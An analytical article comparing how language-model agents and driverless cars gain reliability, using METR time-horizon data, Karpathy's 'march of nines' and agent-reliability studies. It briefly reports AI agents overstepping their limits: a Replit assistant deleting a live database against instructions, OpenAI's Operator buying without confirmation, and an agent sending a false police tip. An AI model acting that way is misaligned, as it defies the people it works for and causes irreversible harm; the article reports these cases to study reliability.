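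This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example where this is often untrue. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying could help only with the rest. In VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel applies the march of nines to agents and recommends checks, limited retries and handing difficult cases to a person. He also warns that shared faults, such as a broken login system, can make many steps fail together.

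#### Measured speed

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the length of task models complete with 50% success was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. For Tesla's self-driving software, it found that average driving time between disengagements, converted from distances in surveys and tracking apps, was doubling about every 20 months. At these rates, a tenfold improvement (3.3 doublings) would take 7 to 20 months in the digital fields and about five and a half years for Tesla.

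Progress on digital tasks has continued since then. The longest time horizons on software tasks were around 100 minutes in early 2025. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The comparison with Tesla is still rough. Drivers may use the software mainly where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't have the data to include it. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, so developers can train models on similar tasks more easily than on real work.

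The bigger problem is that a longer horizon at 50% success is not the same as more nines. METR's fitted curve allows a rough conversion. On its software tasks, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold (e^0.6) each time a task gets twice as long. In the same model, each doubling of the horizon reduces the odds of failure on a given task by the same factor. One more nine therefore takes about

ln 10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.8 doublings

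METR (2026) found an average doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which is about two years per nine. That matches Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine surprisingly well, as well as his estimate of two or three nines in five years. At a doubling time of four months, a nine would take about 15 months.

The same curve implies that a model's horizon at 80% success is about five times shorter than at 50%, which is what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found. At 99% it would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, versus about 70 times if the risk of failure per minute were constant. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability but doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

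Direct measurements of reliability are less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found only small gains across 24 months of model releases. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the same measures, shows moderate gains in highly structured tasks and hardly any in open-ended ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, accepts that some progress is real but concludes that better benchmark scores do not prove that safety failures or errors that build up over many steps have been solved. Language models have clearly gained abilities faster than driverless cars have, but it is still unknown whether they gain the later nines of reliability faster.

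### Driving and language models compared

| Question | Driverless cars | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How do people notice failures? | Crashes, citations, sensor logs | Failed tests for code; complaints, or nothing, for much else |
| Is the correct action clear? | Usually, at least afterwards | Yes if a test exists; often disputed in conversation |
| How narrow is the domain? | Driving, in approved areas | Almost any subject or software |
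| Do users probe for weaknesses? | Occasionally | Often |
| Can the maker use the logs? | Yes, for its own fleet | Only some of them |
| Can the maker restrict exposure? | Yes, by road, area or weather | Yes for tools, less easily for topics |
| How often does the base model change? | Major redesigns every few years | Every few months |
| What does a failure cost? | Sometimes a life | Usually little, occasionally a great deal |

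**Noticing and correcting failures.** Experience is most useful when failures can be detected and somebody knows what should have happened. Code with good tests meets both conditions better than driving does, since a failed test appears within seconds and engineers can repeat it exactly. Conversation meets them less well than driving, because convincing errors go unreported and two experts may disagree about the best answer. Even code can look right when it is wrong. A writer for Fortune (2026) asked the coding agent Claude Code for a simple business strategy game and got one that looked great but had underlying logic that made no sense. A test that only checked whether the game started would not have detected this problem.

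Karpathy thinks the size of the domain may make general software harder than driving, because driving is just one of thousands of things people do. A broader domain could also have more of its total probability in very rare situations, though nobody has measured this for language models. Users add situations of their own. People sometimes stop a Waymo car by putting a traffic cone on it, but they can't try a thousand variations in an afternoon as they can with a chatbot. KataGo's record shows that success against ordinary opponents is little evidence that a system can withstand deliberate attacks.

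Waymo can study everything its cars record, while a language model company may be unable to train on conversations from its business customers, who often give agents their most consequential work. The volume of language model use partly makes up for this. Patel cites a rate of one human driving mistake every seven years. A thousand copies of a coding agent would accumulate seven years of running time in less than three days. Rare failures therefore appear sooner, but they can also do more harm before anyone responds, unless the company starts with a few users.

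Restricting exposure works best when the software enforces it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Removing an agent's permission to delete a database is more reliable than instructing it not to, just as closing a freeway ramp keeps cars off the freeway more reliably than a request to avoid it.

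**Replacing the base model.** METR added measurements of four successive OpenAI models to its page between November 2025 and April 2026. Waymo, by contrast, last made a big change of approach with the fifth generation of its system. It has improved that software since and uses much the same software on its sixth-generation hardware. A new language model can remove a whole class of errors at once, as step-by-step reasoning did with letter counting, but it can also lose old fixes, since any stored only in the old model's weights disappear when the company retires that model. The company can train and test every later model on a collection of past failures, with correct answers and reworded variants.

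When errors do little harm, a company can release a product early and learn from its users, but it also has less reason to track down failures that affect one user in a million. Some agents now do work where neglecting such failures would be dangerous. Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score so that good average behaviour cannot mask rare disasters.

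### Three predictions

If driving is a guide, language model errors that people report should disappear faster than those nobody reports. The evidence supports the prediction for reported errors. KataGo's defences stopped known attacks but not new variants, and an update to one agent preserved only the abilities covered by saved examples. But many errors that nobody reported also disappear in larger models. People are also more likely to report common errors, which the tail model predicts will fall fastest even without reports.

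A randomised test could separate these effects. Researchers would collect 200 failures of similar difficulty, report a random 100 to the developer and keep the others secret. If the next model still failed on 50 of the secret ones and 20 of the reported ones, general improvement would account for about 50 of the 80 reported failures that disappeared, and reporting would account for the other 30. Testing the model on reworded versions of the reported failures would show whether the developer had fixed the problem or only the examples.

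Driving also suggests that fixes will work less well in new settings. This prediction has the best support. Agents with stored corrections did worse in unfamiliar environments, and some kept following old habits after a service had changed. Dolgov says that Waymo's core technology generalises well and that driving on the left is not hard for a computer, but that London and Tokyo still require new data and validation, and winter weather affects everything from the sensors to the control of the car on ice. The prediction is weaker for fixes that supply a general method, such as spelling out a word to count its letters, or that remove a dangerous option, since an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them in any setting.

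Expanding use has also brought new kinds of failure, as expected. A model that could only write text could not have sent a false tip to the police, bought something or deleted a database. METR's comparison suggests how large the setback can be when models move to a new kind of work. In early 2025, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. That put them roughly two years behind, although they were growing at a similar rate. The evidence can't show whether new kinds of failure have become more frequent per task because the reports, like those about Waymo and school buses, lack the exposure data needed to calculate a rate.

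### Where the analogy is strongest

The analogy to driving is weakest for coding tasks where tests cover what matters and a person can undo the result. Failures there do little harm and are easy to spot, retries often help, and every failed test can become a training example. Progress should therefore be faster than in driving, and so far it has been. The analogy is stronger for production code when a mistake can get past the tests and do lasting damage, which is the case Karpathy had in mind.

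Like driving, open conversation has a long tail of rare situations, but it lacks some of the things that helped Waymo learn. Most of a language model's errors do less harm than a crash, so the analogy overstates the danger of a typical mistake. It may also overstate how much companies will learn from deployment, because a convincing wrong answer leaves less evidence than a collision. For obscure factual errors in particular, years of conversations could bring less improvement than as many years of driving would bring to a fleet.

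Driving is the best guide for agents that act without supervision. Their mistakes can be irreversible and may look like successes in a log, and nobody is there to step in. Dolgov's warning about driver assistance applies directly to these agents. He told Collison that a system with a human driver needs drastically fewer nines of reliability and that removing the driver is a qualitative jump. Waymo argues that supervision can hide failures, because people resolve situations that a car would otherwise have to handle alone. A coding agent may have a clean record because its users reject bad commands, much as Tesla's drivers brake to prevent crashes.

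Karpathy suspects that driverless cars also rely on people in remote operations centres more than passengers realise, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. A company that wants to let an agent work alone should therefore look at how often people step in to prevent its failures. If users review 10,000 commands and block 20 that would have caused damage, the agent's unsupervised failure rate is at least 1 in 500, even if no damage has occurred.
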